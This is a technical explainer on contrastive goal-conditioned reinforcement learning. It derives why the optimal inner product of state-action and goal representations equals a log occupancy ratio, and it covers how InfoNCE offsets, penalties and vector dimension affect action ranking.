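# What the inner products of contrastive goal-conditioned representations estimate

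## Goals, future states and contrastive training

Contrastive goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, to reach whatever goal a user names, without a hand-written reward. The agent learns two functions that each output a vector, or list of numbers. One function takes the current state and a possible action, and the other takes a goal. The inner product of the two vectors is calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training makes this inner product large when the goal tends to come after the action, and the agent then favours actions that give a large inner product with the goal it has been set.

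Most later work starts from the version of contrastive training in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) increased the depth of the networks from the usual two to five layers to as many as 1,024, and improved performance twofold to fiftyfold on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

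### Rewards, values and goals

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (such as the angles of a robot's joints or a camera image) and takes an action $a$, which leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from one run.

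Normally a designer also writes a reward function $r(s,a)$, which pays the agent a number at each step. The agent's objective is the sum of these payments, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a payment $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The value function, or Q-function, is the total the agent can expect after a particular first move:

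$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses every action after the first. An agent that knows Q can act well by comparing the actions available now, without planning ahead. But Q is always defined for a particular policy, because a first action that is excellent when followed by competent behaviour can be worthless if the agent acts poorly afterwards.

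Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy, $\pi(a \mid s,g)$, to reach a goal $g$ given as input alongside the state $s$. The goal is usually also a state. One network can then handle many tasks, but training it still requires a learning signal, and the obvious rewards all have problems.

The simplest reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, but an agent that never reaches the goal learns nothing from it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) avoids much of this problem by relabelling a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at the state the agent did reach. With this method, a robot arm learned to push, slide and pick up objects from yes-or-no rewards alone. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) describes a further problem in continuous spaces. If there is any randomness in the movement, the probability of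 landing on exactly the goal's coordinates is zero, so the true Q-function for an exact-match reward is zero everywhere. Rewarding the agent for coming within, say, five centimetres of the goal solves this, but requires someone to choose the distance.

Rewarding an agent at every step for being close to the goal works in open space but fails around walls. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent in a two-dimensional maze with a reward based on its straight-line distance to the goal, and the agent never arrived in five runs. It settled in a corridor where further progress required first moving away from the goal. Relabelling succeeded in only one run out of five. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a walking robot with a straight-line reward similarly presses itself against the wall nearest the goal. The designers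 fixed this by placing ten waypoints by hand along a route they already knew.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, isolated the choice of distance more carefully. They added the distance to the reward through a formula that provably leaves the best policy almost unchanged in their setting, so any effect had to come from how the agent learned. In a small grid world with a strip of lava and a single gap, straight-line distance gave no detectable gain over the plain goal reward and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. Shortest-path distance did speed up learning there, but in a second task some agents trained on it got stuck in loops. Computing a shortest path also requires a map of the obstacles, and when the goal is a photograph, it is hard even to define a distance by hand.

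### Discounted state occupancy

Contrastive methods replace distance in space with a fact about time, namely how often the goal turns up after this action, and how soon. The precise quantity is the discounted state occupancy:

$$p(g \mid s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} w_k\,P(s_k = g \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a), \qquad w_k = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}$$

The term $P(s_k = g \mid \ldots)$ is the probability of being at $g$ exactly $k$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The weights $w_k$ shrink as $k$ grows and add up to 1, so the weighted sum is a probability distribution over states (a density if the states are continuous).

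Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an action takes a robot to a doorway in exactly three steps. If the robot passes straight through and never returns, the doorway's occupancy is $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$. If it stays there permanently, every later step also counts, and the occupancy is 0.81. If it has a 50% chance of getting there and stays if it does, the occupancy is 0.405. So occupancy is higher when the robot arrives sooner, arrives more reliably, or stays longer. The effect of staying is easy to overlook when the method is described as learning to "reach" goals.

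There is no need to compute the infinite sum, because sampling from it is easy. One draws a step count $k$ from the geometric distribution, which gives each $k \ge 1$ the probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$, then finds $(s,a)$ in a recorded trajectory and takes the state $k$ steps later. That state is a sample from the occupancy for the behaviour that produced the recording. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting in the 2022 experiments, $k$ has a mean of 100 and a median of 69, and about one draw in twenty exceeds 300.

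Papers differ on which time step the sum starts from. The formula above starts at $k=1$, the first state after the action, as does *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023). The 2022 paper starts at $t=0$, as does *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024), which also puts an extra factor of $\gamma$ into the reward. *C-Learning* starts from 1 in its definition and from 0 in its sampling recipe. Starting from 0 includes the present state as a future state, with weight $1-\gamma$, and multiplies the occupancy of every other state by $\gamma$. For a goal the agent has not yet reached, that factor is the same for every action, so the ranking of actions does not change, but the values need adjusting before they can be compared between papers that start from different steps.

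### Learning by comparison

Estimating the occupancy directly would require a model that assigns a probability to every possible future state. If the states are camera images, that means every possible image. Most of that effort goes into modelling detail. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) note in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* that an image may hold thousands of bits of information, while a label that picks one of 1,024 categories holds ten.

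Contrastive learning avoids this by training a network to recognise future states instead of generating them. Each training example has an anchor, here a state-action pair $(s,a)$, a positive and some negatives. The positive is a state that followed the anchor, drawn by the geometric recipe. The negatives are states drawn from elsewhere, usually from the futures of other, randomly chosen anchors. The network is trained to tell positives from negatives.

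It does so through two encoders. One, $\phi(s,a)$, maps the anchor to a vector, and the other, $\psi(g)$, maps a candidate future state to a vector of the same length. Their inner product is the score, which the literature also calls the critic:

$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

The score can be any real number. To turn it into a prediction, the 2022 algorithm passes it through the logistic function $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ and reads the result as the probability that $g$ is a positive. A score of 0 means an even chance, 3 means about 95 per cent, and −3 about 5 per cent. The training loss for one positive $g^{+}$ and one negative $g^{-}$ is

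$$-\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,g^{+})\big) - \log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^{-}))\big)$$

which is small when the positive scores high and the negative scores low. This is the binary NCE loss (for noise-contrastive estimation). The main alternative, the InfoNCE loss of van den Oord and colleagues, sets the network a multiple-choice question: given one positive mixed in with many negatives, pick out the positive.

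The term "negative" is slightly misleading. It refers to where a state came from, and the agent may still be able to reach that state. A doorway that every trajectory passes through will often be a negative for anchors that lead to it. Training does not filter out such negatives and does not need to. They are why the ideal score is the logarithm of a ratio rather than of a plain probability.

### One round of the 2022 algorithm

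The algorithm alternates between training the encoders and training the policy, and goes back to the environment for fresh data as it runs. With the published settings, a training batch for the encoders goes like this:

1. Draw 256 state-action pairs at random from the replay buffer, a store of up to a million recorded steps. These are the anchors.
2. For each anchor, draw a step count from the geometric distribution and look up the state that many steps later in the same trajectory. This gives 256 future states.
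3. Run the anchors through $\phi$ and the future states through $\psi$. Each comes out as a vector of 64 numbers.
4. Take the inner product of every anchor with every future state, which fills a 256-by-256 grid with 65,536 scores.
5. Label the 256 entries on the diagonal, where an anchor meets its own future, as positives. Label the other 65,280 as negatives.
6. Compute the binary loss over the whole grid and adjust both encoders to reduce it.

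Step 4 saves computation because the goal encoder doesn't take the anchor as input. Each future state needs encoding only once, and then serves as a positive in its own row and as a negative in 255 others. Eysenbach and colleagues left the vectors at the lengths learned in training. They tried scaling every vector to the same length and found no consistent benefit.

Next comes the actor step, which trains the policy. The algorithm draws states from the buffer and pairs them with goals, which are also states from the buffer, picked at random. The policy proposes an action for each pair, the encoders score it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that its proposals score higher:

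$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,\,g,\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,g)}\big[f(s,a,g)\big]$$

With only a few actions, one could score them all and take the best. A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so a network has to learn which action scores highest. Eysenbach and colleagues trained this policy on states paired with random goals. When they instead used goals that had really followed each state, the policy did consistently worse, perhaps because it was trained only on easy goals. Using future states does not seem to hurt in every case, since they themselves did so when learning from a fixed dataset, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues do so with data collected during training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also replace the inner product with a distance between the two vectors and the binary loss with a form of InfoNCE.

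The procedure uses neither rewards nor distances in space, yet it is competitive with more complex methods. On the hardest of the 2022 tasks with direct access to the state, in which a robot arm moves an object from one bin to another, it was the only one of the methods compared that succeeded. When it worked from camera images, its success rate on that task stayed below 50 per cent, but the other methods made no progress. On a maze task where the goal was a pair of coordinates, it performed worse than a method that models future states directly, though such modelling would be expected to be easiest there.

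### Where the method came from

The idea of describing a state by what comes after it goes back to Dayan (1993). *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* argued that a learner should generalise between two states to the extent that their successors are alike. It proposed the successor representation, which gives, for each state, the discounted time the agent can expect to spend in every other state. This is a table when there are few states, but continuous states rule out a table, and the later work is largely about what to learn instead. In 2018, contrastive predictive coding supplied the comparison of true futures with random ones, mainly to learn useful features from speech, images and text. *C-Learning* used the comparison to choose actions, with a classifier that learns partly from its own predictions at the next step. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning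 Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, extended Dayan's table to continuous spaces by learning how much more time the agent spends in a state than the data would suggest on average. They also studied a version that writes this quantity as an inner product of two learned vectors. (They count from $t=0$ and leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, so their totals come to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1.) The 2022 paper connected the two lines of work, showing that *C-Learning* was already a form of contrastive learning and that a simpler version, which learns only from recorded futures, does about as well.

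In ordinary reinforcement learning, we can start to work out what an agent is pursuing by reading its reward function. Contrastive goal-conditioned methods have no reward function to read. They train two networks to distinguish real future states from random ones, and a policy to increase the inner product of the networks' outputs. To understand what the agent is pursuing, we therefore need to know what quantity this inner product estimates.

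## Why the optimal inner product is a value function

At the minimum of the binary NCE loss, the inner product equals $\log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$. The numerator is the discounted occupancy, or how often the goal follows action $a$ in state $s$, and the denominator is the marginal, or how often the goal appears among the futures of all anchors. Eysenbach and colleagues proved in 2022 that the numerator is a Q-function. The inner product is therefore the logarithm of a value function, shifted by an amount that depends only on the goal. The proof has three steps, each of which can be checked by hand on a small example.

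In the example, an agent at a start state S has two actions. The action "short" leads to the goal G with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end D. The action "long" always leads to a waypoint W, and from there to G one step later. The agent cannot leave G or D. The discount factor is 0.9, and the data contain only two anchors, S with "short" and S with "long", in equal numbers. The agent has no choices after its first move, so the example does not depend on how it behaves later.

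### From rewards to probabilities

The proof starts from a reward that nobody needs to compute in practice. At each step, it pays the agent in proportion to the probability that the next state is the goal:

$$r_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(s_1 = g \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a)$$

A payment at time $t$, which the Q-function multiplies by $\gamma^t$, concerns the state at time $t+1$. Averaged over everywhere the agent might be at time $t$, it is simply $(1-\gamma)$ times the probability of being at $g$ one step later. So

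$$Q_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_{t+1}=g \mid s,a) = p(g \mid s,a)$$

where the last step writes $k$ for $t+1$, which turns the sum into the definition of the occupancy. This is Proposition 1 of the 2022 paper, with the occupancy counted from the first state after the action.

In the example, an agent that takes "long" earns nothing at S, because the next state is W. At W the next state is certain to be G, so the agent earns 0.1, which discounting reduces to 0.09. It then earns 0.1 at every step, which adds 0.81 after discounting, for a total of 0.9. An agent that takes "short" earns 0.05 at S, and half the time it goes on to earn 0.1 per step at G, which adds 0.45 for a total of 0.5. These totals equal the occupancies of G, because the agent is at G in half of all futures after "short" and at every step but the first after "long".

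A Q-function describes what would happen if the agent took an action, whereas recordings show what happened when someone took it. The two agree only if nothing outside the recorded state influenced both the choice of action and its result. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) gives an example where they differ. A short corridor runs beside lava, and the wind sometimes pushes anyone moving forward into it. The expert demonstrator can observe the wind and moves forward only when it is favourable, but the recordings leave the wind out. In the data, moving forward is almost always followed by reaching the goal, so its contrastive score is high. A learner that moves forward in any wind does much worse than the expert did. The score correctly reflects the recorded frequencies, but it is not the value of the action.

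### The minimum of the loss

The second step finds the score that minimises the binary loss. Take one anchor $(s,a)$ and one candidate state $g$. Training presents $g$ as a positive for this anchor with probability $p(g \mid s,a)$ and as a negative with probability $p(g)$. The pair's contribution to the expected loss is therefore

$$L(f) = -\,p(g \mid s,a)\,\log\sigma(f)\;-\;p(g)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(f)\big)$$

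apart from a factor for how common the anchor is, which multiplies both terms and has no effect on where the minimum lies. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(f)$ is $-(1-\sigma(f))$, and the derivative of $-\log(1-\sigma(f))$ is $\sigma(f)$, so

$$L'(f) = -\,p(g \mid s,a)\,\big(1-\sigma(f)\big) + p(g)\,\sigma(f)$$

Setting this to zero gives $\sigma(f)/(1-\sigma(f)) = p(g \mid s,a)/p(g)$. For the logistic function, the left-hand side is just $e^{f}$. Hence

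$$f^{*}(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The second derivative, $[p(g \mid s,a)+p(g)]\,\sigma(f)(1-\sigma(f))$, is always positive, so there is only one minimum.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the network is equally likely to see a positive or a negative, the probability that a given $g$ is a positive is $p(g \mid s,a)/[p(g \mid s,a)+p(g)]$, and a perfect classifier outputs this probability. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach et al.) had used this relation to turn a classifier's output into a density over future states.

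Huang and colleagues state the conditions the argument needs. The loss determines the score only for anchors that occur in the data and states that can be sampled as negatives. Anywhere else, a trained network's score is an extrapolation. If a state never follows an anchor, the loss keeps falling as the score decreases, so the optimum is $f^*=-\infty$, or $e^{f^*}=0$.

For the example, the marginal of each state is the average of its two occupancies, and the optimal scores follow:

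| | G | D | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy after "short" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Occupancy after "long" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Marginal | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score after "short" | −0.34 | 0.69 | −∞ |
| Score after "long" | 0.25 | −∞ | 0.69 |

A perfectly trained classifier would give G a 42 per cent chance of being a positive for "short" and a 56 per cent chance for "long". The chance for "short" is below one half, even though "short" is a reasonable way to reach G, because G is even more common after "long".

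### From the ratio to a choice of action

Putting the two results together gives Lemma 4.1 of the 2022 paper:

$$e^{f^{*}(s,a,g)} = \frac{Q_g(s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The goal is fixed while the agent chooses an action, so $p(g)$ is the same for every action. Taking a logarithm preserves order, so the action with the highest score also has the highest Q, and the agent can find it without knowing $p(g)$. In the example, the action with a Q of 0.9 scores 0.25, and the action with a Q of 0.5 scores −0.34.

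The same argument does not justify comparing scores between goals. After "long", W has a higher score than G (0.69 against 0.25), although the agent spends nine times as much discounted time at G. W's score is high because only "long" leads there. Lemma 4.1 describes $1/p(g)$ as a constant, but it is constant only for a fixed goal.

*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) points out two limits on the ranking result. The ranking is guaranteed only for an exactly optimised score, so a trained network may get the order wrong. The result also assumes that the score can take any value, but some contrastive methods use the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which lies between −1 and 1. Without further scaling, such a score cannot represent a ratio above 2.7 or below 0.37, so the guarantee no longer applies.

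There is a subtler difference when the policy is random. The actor step maximises the average score, and therefore the average of $\log Q$ rather than the average of $Q$. This makes no difference if the policy can put all its probability on one action, but on image tasks Eysenbach and colleagues add a term that encourages the policy to stay random. Suppose one policy always takes an action worth 0.5, and another chooses equally often between actions worth 0.9 and 0.2. The second policy has the higher average value, 0.55, but the lower average logarithm, −0.86 against −0.69. Training on the score therefore penalises an occasional bad action more than training on $Q$ would.

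### Valuing any reward on states

The ratio is also useful beyond reaching a single goal, because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward. Blier and colleagues write this as $V = MR$, where $R$ lists the reward at each state and $M$ is Dayan's table of discounted times. If we know the occupancies, we can therefore compute an action's value under any reward $r$ on states by averaging $r$ over the action's discounted future and dividing by $1-\gamma$.

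The contrastive score does not give the occupancy itself, only its ratio to the marginal. That is enough, as Mazoure, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Value Learning*, showed. States from the marginal are easy to sample, and the ratio corrects for having sampled them from the wrong distribution:

$$Q_r(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g)}\Big[e^{f^{*}(s,a,g)}\,r(g)\Big]$$

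Statisticians call such a correction factor an importance weight. If a state is twice as common after this action as in general, its reward is multiplied by two.

Suppose that in the example the reward per step is 1 at G, −2 at D and −1 at W. For "short", the weights are 0.714 for G, 2 for D and 0 for W. The weighted average reward is $0.7 \times 0.714 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 \times (-2) = -0.5$, and dividing by 0.1 gives −5. For "long", the weights are 1.286, 0 and 2, so the average is $0.7 \times 1.286 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 \times (-1) = 0.8$, which gives 8. Calculating the values directly gives the same results. "Long" receives −1 at W and then 1 per step forever from the second step, which has a discounted value of 9, so its total is 8. "Short" has an even chance of +10 and −20, which averages −5.

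Mazoure and colleagues train with InfoNCE, which leaves an offset undetermined for each anchor, so they need an extra penalty to determine it. Valuing an action also requires its score against many future states, which takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, they replace the vectors with random cosine features, whose inner product approximates $e^{\phi^\top\psi}$. They can then combine the features of all the future states into a single reward-weighted average vector and value an action with one inner product.

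On 50 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with a fixed set of recordings, Mazoure and colleagues' method scored considerably higher overall than conservative Q-learning, a strong method for learning from recorded data. On four tasks with camera images, it was far ahead on two, about level on a third, and behind on closing a drawer, where every method varied widely between runs. On a simple car-on-a-hill problem, the contrastive values had the same shape as those from a standard algorithm, up to rescaling. Because the values describe the behaviour in the recordings, the method makes one step of improvement on that behaviour and does not find the best policy for the new reward.

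Valuing a mixture of rewards is harder than ranking actions for one goal. Because the score sits in an exponent, an error of 0.7 doubles a state's weight. If the error is the same for all actions, it doesn't change their ranking for reaching that state, but it does distort how much that state's reward counts relative to the others'. Rare states can also be missed in sampling. A state with marginal 0.001 and occupancy 0.5 has a weight of 500, yet a modest sample from the marginal may not contain it.

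### Mutual information and word vectors

The log ratio has a longer history in the study of language, where its name is pointwise mutual information. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The pointwise mutual information of $x$ and $y$, $\log[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))]$, compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were independent. When $x$ is the anchor $(s,a)$ and $y$ is a future state $g$, dividing the numerator and denominator by $p(s,a)$ gives the optimal score, $\log[p(g \mid s,a)/p(g)]$. A score of zero means that $g$ is as likely as usual after this action. The average optimal score over all positive pairs is the mutual information between actions and futures, which is 0.24 nats in the example. Identifying which of the two actions the agent took requires 0.69 nats, so one future state provides about a third of that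 on average.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, found the same optimum in word2vec, a popular program that learns two vectors for each word, one as a word and one as a context. Word2vec uses the same logistic loss to make the inner product of a word vector and a context vector high for words that appear near each other in a text and low for random pairs. The optimal inner product is $\mathrm{PMI} - \log k$, where $k$ is the number of negatives per positive. The shift is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect rankings. Contrastive reinforcement learning replaces the word with a state and action. It also replaces the nearby words with states drawn from the discounted future, and only this second change turns the association score into a value.

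A common word such as "the" appears near almost everything, so it has a low PMI with any particular word. Similarly, a state that the agent passes through on most trajectories has a score near zero for most anchors, even when those anchors reliably lead to it.

### What a finite vector can hold

Both derivations optimize the score of each pair separately, as if changing one score had no effect on the others. But the scores are inner products of vectors that many pairs share. These scores form a table with a row for every anchor and a column for every goal. If the vectors have $d$ entries, every row of the table is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows, so the table has rank at most $d$. If the table of optimal scores has a higher rank, the inner products can't match it exactly, no matter how large the networks are or how long they train.

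Vectors with two entries are enough for the example, because it has only two anchors. If $\phi(\text{short})=(1,0)$ and $\phi(\text{long})=(0,1)$, the entries of $\psi(g)$ are the two scores for goal $g$, with a large negative number in place of −∞. Vectors with one entry cannot reproduce the table, because its two rows are not multiples of each other. But a representation too small to hold the values can still be large enough to choose actions. For example, $\phi(\text{short})=-1$ and $\phi(\text{long})=1$, with $\psi$ positive for G and W and negative for D, rank the two actions correctly for all three goals.

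*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) gives a more striking example for a closely related method, which fits the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. On a ring of cells where the agent can step left, step right or stay, two numbers per vector are enough to pick the best action for every goal, however many cells there are. Each cell becomes a point on a circle, and the inner product is highest for the action that leaves the agent closest to the goal. On a grid in $n$ dimensions whose edges wrap around, $2n$ numbers are enough. In continuous spaces, no finite number of entries reproduces the ratio exactly. Touati and Ollivier showed that such compact solutions exist in general, but could not show that training finds them.

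The accuracy lost by limiting the vectors to a given dimension depends on the structure of the table. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, analyse an InfoNCE-type loss. They write the PMI as a sum of patterns, ordered by strength, each the product of a function of the anchor and a function of the candidate. Vectors with $D$ entries can capture the $D$ strongest patterns, and the excess loss is at most proportional to the combined squared strength of the rest. Halving this bound takes about twice as many entries if the squared strength of the $i$-th pattern falls off as $i^{-2}$, and about 1.4 times as many if it falls off as $i^{-3}$. The strength typically falls off quickly when the PMI is smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar partners.

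This bound assumes that the PMI is finite and continuous everywhere. The assumption fails when some anchors can never reach some goals, as happens with dead ends, one-way doors, and D in the example. A weaker result from Li and colleagues still applies. If the PMI of positive pairs has a finite average magnitude, networks can get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss, provided that the dimension can grow.

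Levy and Goldberg measured the gap for word vectors trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of about 190,000. With one negative per positive, the training objective was 31 per cent away from its optimum for vectors of 100 entries, 29 per cent for 500 entries and 7 per cent for 1,000. Being closer to the optimum did not always improve results. A cruder table that almost reached the optimum did slightly better than word2vec on some tests of word similarity but worse on some analogy questions.

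Levy and Goldberg also noticed that when the vectors are too short, the errors fall mostly on rare pairs, because a pair's weight in the loss depends on how often it appears as a positive or a negative. For an agent, the least accurate scores are therefore likely to be those for goals that rarely appear in its data. The 2022 algorithm works well with vectors of 64 entries, and with only 16 when it learns from a fixed dataset, which suggests that an agent can choose good actions without the whole table being accurate.

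Guarantees based on the accuracy of the values are much weaker. Huang and colleagues adapt an argument from the 2022 paper to show that if the estimated Q is within $\delta$ of the true one everywhere, an agent that always takes the top-scoring action does at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the policy it started from. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is $198\,\delta$. When Q is a probability, the loss can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once $\delta$ is just over 0.005.

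### What "value" means here

In a space with finitely many states, this Q is a probability between 0 and 1. In a continuous space, it is a probability density, which can be any positive number and depends on the units. Measuring a position on a floor in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 10,000. The score does not change, because the marginal shrinks by the same factor. Multiplying the density by the size of a small region around the goal gives a probability.

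Ranking actions by density can differ from ranking them by success as a user would define it. Suppose one action puts 30 per cent of its discounted future within a one-centimetre stretch around the goal, and another puts 90 per cent within a five-centimetre stretch. If both spread that time evenly, the densities are 30 and 18 per metre, so the optimal score ranks the first action higher. But in the 2022 paper's manipulation benchmarks, anything within five centimetres counts as a success, and by that standard the second action is three times as good.

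Most of the value can come from staying at the goal. Of the 0.9 that "long" is worth in the example, the moment of arrival contributes 0.09 and remaining at G contributes the other 0.81. How far this affects the choice of action depends on what counts as a goal. If the states are discrete, the goal is a complete state and later behaviour depends only on the current state, the occupancy splits into two factors:

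$$p(g \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T-1}\big]\cdot h(g)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps until the agent first arrives (with $\gamma^{T-1}=0$ if it never does), and $h(g)$ is the discounted share of time it spends at $g$ from then on, including the arrival. Because $h(g)$ does not depend on what the agent did before arriving and is also a factor in the marginal, it cancels from the ratio. If the agent left G immediately and never returned, the occupancies would fall to 0.05 and 0.09 and the marginal to 0.07, but the scores would still be −0.34 and 0.25. Under these conditions, Q is higher when the agent stays at the goal, but the score depends only on how soon and how reliably the agent arrives.

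This cancellation can fail when the recordings come from pursuing several different commanded goals, or when goals describe only part of the state. In one of the 2022 tasks, a four-legged robot must reach a position in a U-shaped maze, and the goal leaves out its speed and posture. Running through the position and stopping there both count as reaching the goal, but they lead to different futures. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that leads the robot to pass through the position only at step 10 has an occupancy of 0.04. An action that leads it to arrive at step 20 and stay there has an occupancy of 0.14, so the slower action gets the higher score.

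## How the loss and the negative examples set the baseline

The optimal score measures a goal's occupancy relative to a baseline, which is the marginal $p(g)$ in the derivation above. That result assumes the binary loss, one negative per positive, and negatives that are futures of randomly chosen anchors. Implementations often differ from this setup. Even the 2022 code uses 255 negatives per positive, and much later work uses InfoNCE. Some of these changes don't affect which action the agent prefers, but others can make it prefer a worse one.

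### An offset for every action

InfoNCE asks the network to pick the anchor's true future, $g_1$, from a list of $N$ states whose other members come from the marginal. With $x$ standing for the anchor $(s,a)$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(x,g_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(x,g_j)}}$$

Bayes' rule gives the best possible answer to this multiple-choice question. If candidate $i$ is the positive, the probability of seeing this particular list is $p(g_i \mid x)$ times the marginals of all the other candidates. That equals $p(g_i \mid x)/p(g_i)$ times the marginals of all $N$ candidates, and the last product is the same whichever candidate is the positive. So the probability that candidate $i$ is the positive is its ratio divided by the sum of the ratios in the list. The network reproduces these probabilities whenever $e^{f}$ is proportional to the ratio:

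$$f^{*}(x,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid x)}{p(g)} - \log c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ can be any positive function of the anchor. Adding a constant to all of one anchor's scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change.

In the running example, suppose training adds 1 to every score for "short". Its score for G rises from −0.34 to 0.66, while the score for "long" remains 0.25. The InfoNCE loss does not change, but the agent now takes "short", which has a Q of 0.5, over "long", which has a Q of 0.9. The binary loss would increase, because under that loss a score of 0.66 means a 66 per cent chance that G is a positive, and the correct figure is 42 per cent.

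An inner product can easily include such an offset. If one entry of $\psi(g)$ has the same value for every goal, the matching entry of $\phi(s,a)$ shifts that action's scores for all goals by the same amount. The underlying problem is that InfoNCE trains the network to rank goals for one anchor, while the agent needs to rank actions for one goal. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* also identifies this mismatch, and *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) notes that InfoNCE alone does not make scores comparable between actions.

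### Holding the offset constant

Eysenbach and colleagues deal with the offset by adding a penalty to the loss, with a weight of 0.01:

$$\Big(\log \sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{f(x,g_j)}\Big)^{2}$$

The penalty is the square of the log-sum-exp of an anchor's scores over a batch of $B$ states. It works because the ratio $p(g \mid x)/p(g)$ has the same average for every anchor. Its average over states drawn from the marginal is $\sum_g p(g)\,\frac{p(g \mid x)}{p(g)} = \sum_g p(g \mid x) = 1$. The sum in the penalty is therefore about $B/c(x)$, and the penalty is smallest when this sum equals 1, so $c(x) = B$ for every anchor. Eysenbach and colleagues' derivation replaces the sum with an average and gets $c(x) = 1$. Using the sum instead lowers all scores by $\log B$, which doesn't affect the agent's choices because the shift is the same for every action.

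The same fact can be used to correct the scores after training. Zheng and colleagues point out that one can estimate $c(x)$ by scoring the anchor against many states from the data. For "short" with its extra 1, the average of $e^{f}$ over the marginal is $e$ instead of 1. Subtracting the logarithm of that average restores the score of −0.34.

The penalty keeps the offset only roughly constant, because the batch also contains the anchor's own positive, and a positive with a very large ratio can outweigh the other 255 states. Take an action that spends half its future in one rare state, with a marginal of 0.001, and otherwise has the same futures as the average action. Its ratio for the rare state is about 500. With a batch of 256, the log-sum-exp of its log ratios averages about 5.9, compared with 5.5 for an action whose futures are all ordinary. At the minimum of the penalty, the first action's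 scores are about 0.4 too low relative to the second's. If the first action is better for reaching some other goal by less than about 40 per cent, the scores wrongly rank the second action higher.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues call the penalty essential and give it a weight of 0.1, ten times the original. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) says that control requires it. Both papers cite earlier work for these claims and report no new test, but the theoretical reason for the penalty is clear enough.

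With the penalty in place, the offset does not seem to hurt InfoNCE's performance. In the 2022 experiments, the InfoNCE version did better than the binary version on three tasks. Bortkiewicz and colleagues later compared ten losses, all with the penalty, on simulated walking and pushing tasks. Binary NCE and a version of Touati and Ollivier's loss, whose optimum is the ratio itself, were among the four weakest. Both losses determine every score even without the penalty, yet the InfoNCE variants did better. The comparison used distances between vectors as scores, so it is only indirect evidence about inner products.

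### Asking which anchor came first

One can also turn the multiple-choice question round, by giving the network one future state and asking which of many anchors led to it. The sum in the denominator then runs over anchors instead of goals:

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(x_1,g)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{f(x_j,g)}}$$

Now a number added to all the scores of one goal cancels, while a number added to the scores of one action does not. The optimum is

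$$f^{*}(x,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid x)}{p(g)\,C(g)}$$

where $C(g)$ can be any positive function of the goal. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, use this reversed loss to train a robot to stack cubes. Like $p(g)$, $C(g)$ is the same for every action, so the ranking holds without a penalty. If training adds 1 to the scores for G in the running example, "short" has 0.66 and "long" has 1.25, and the agent still takes "long".

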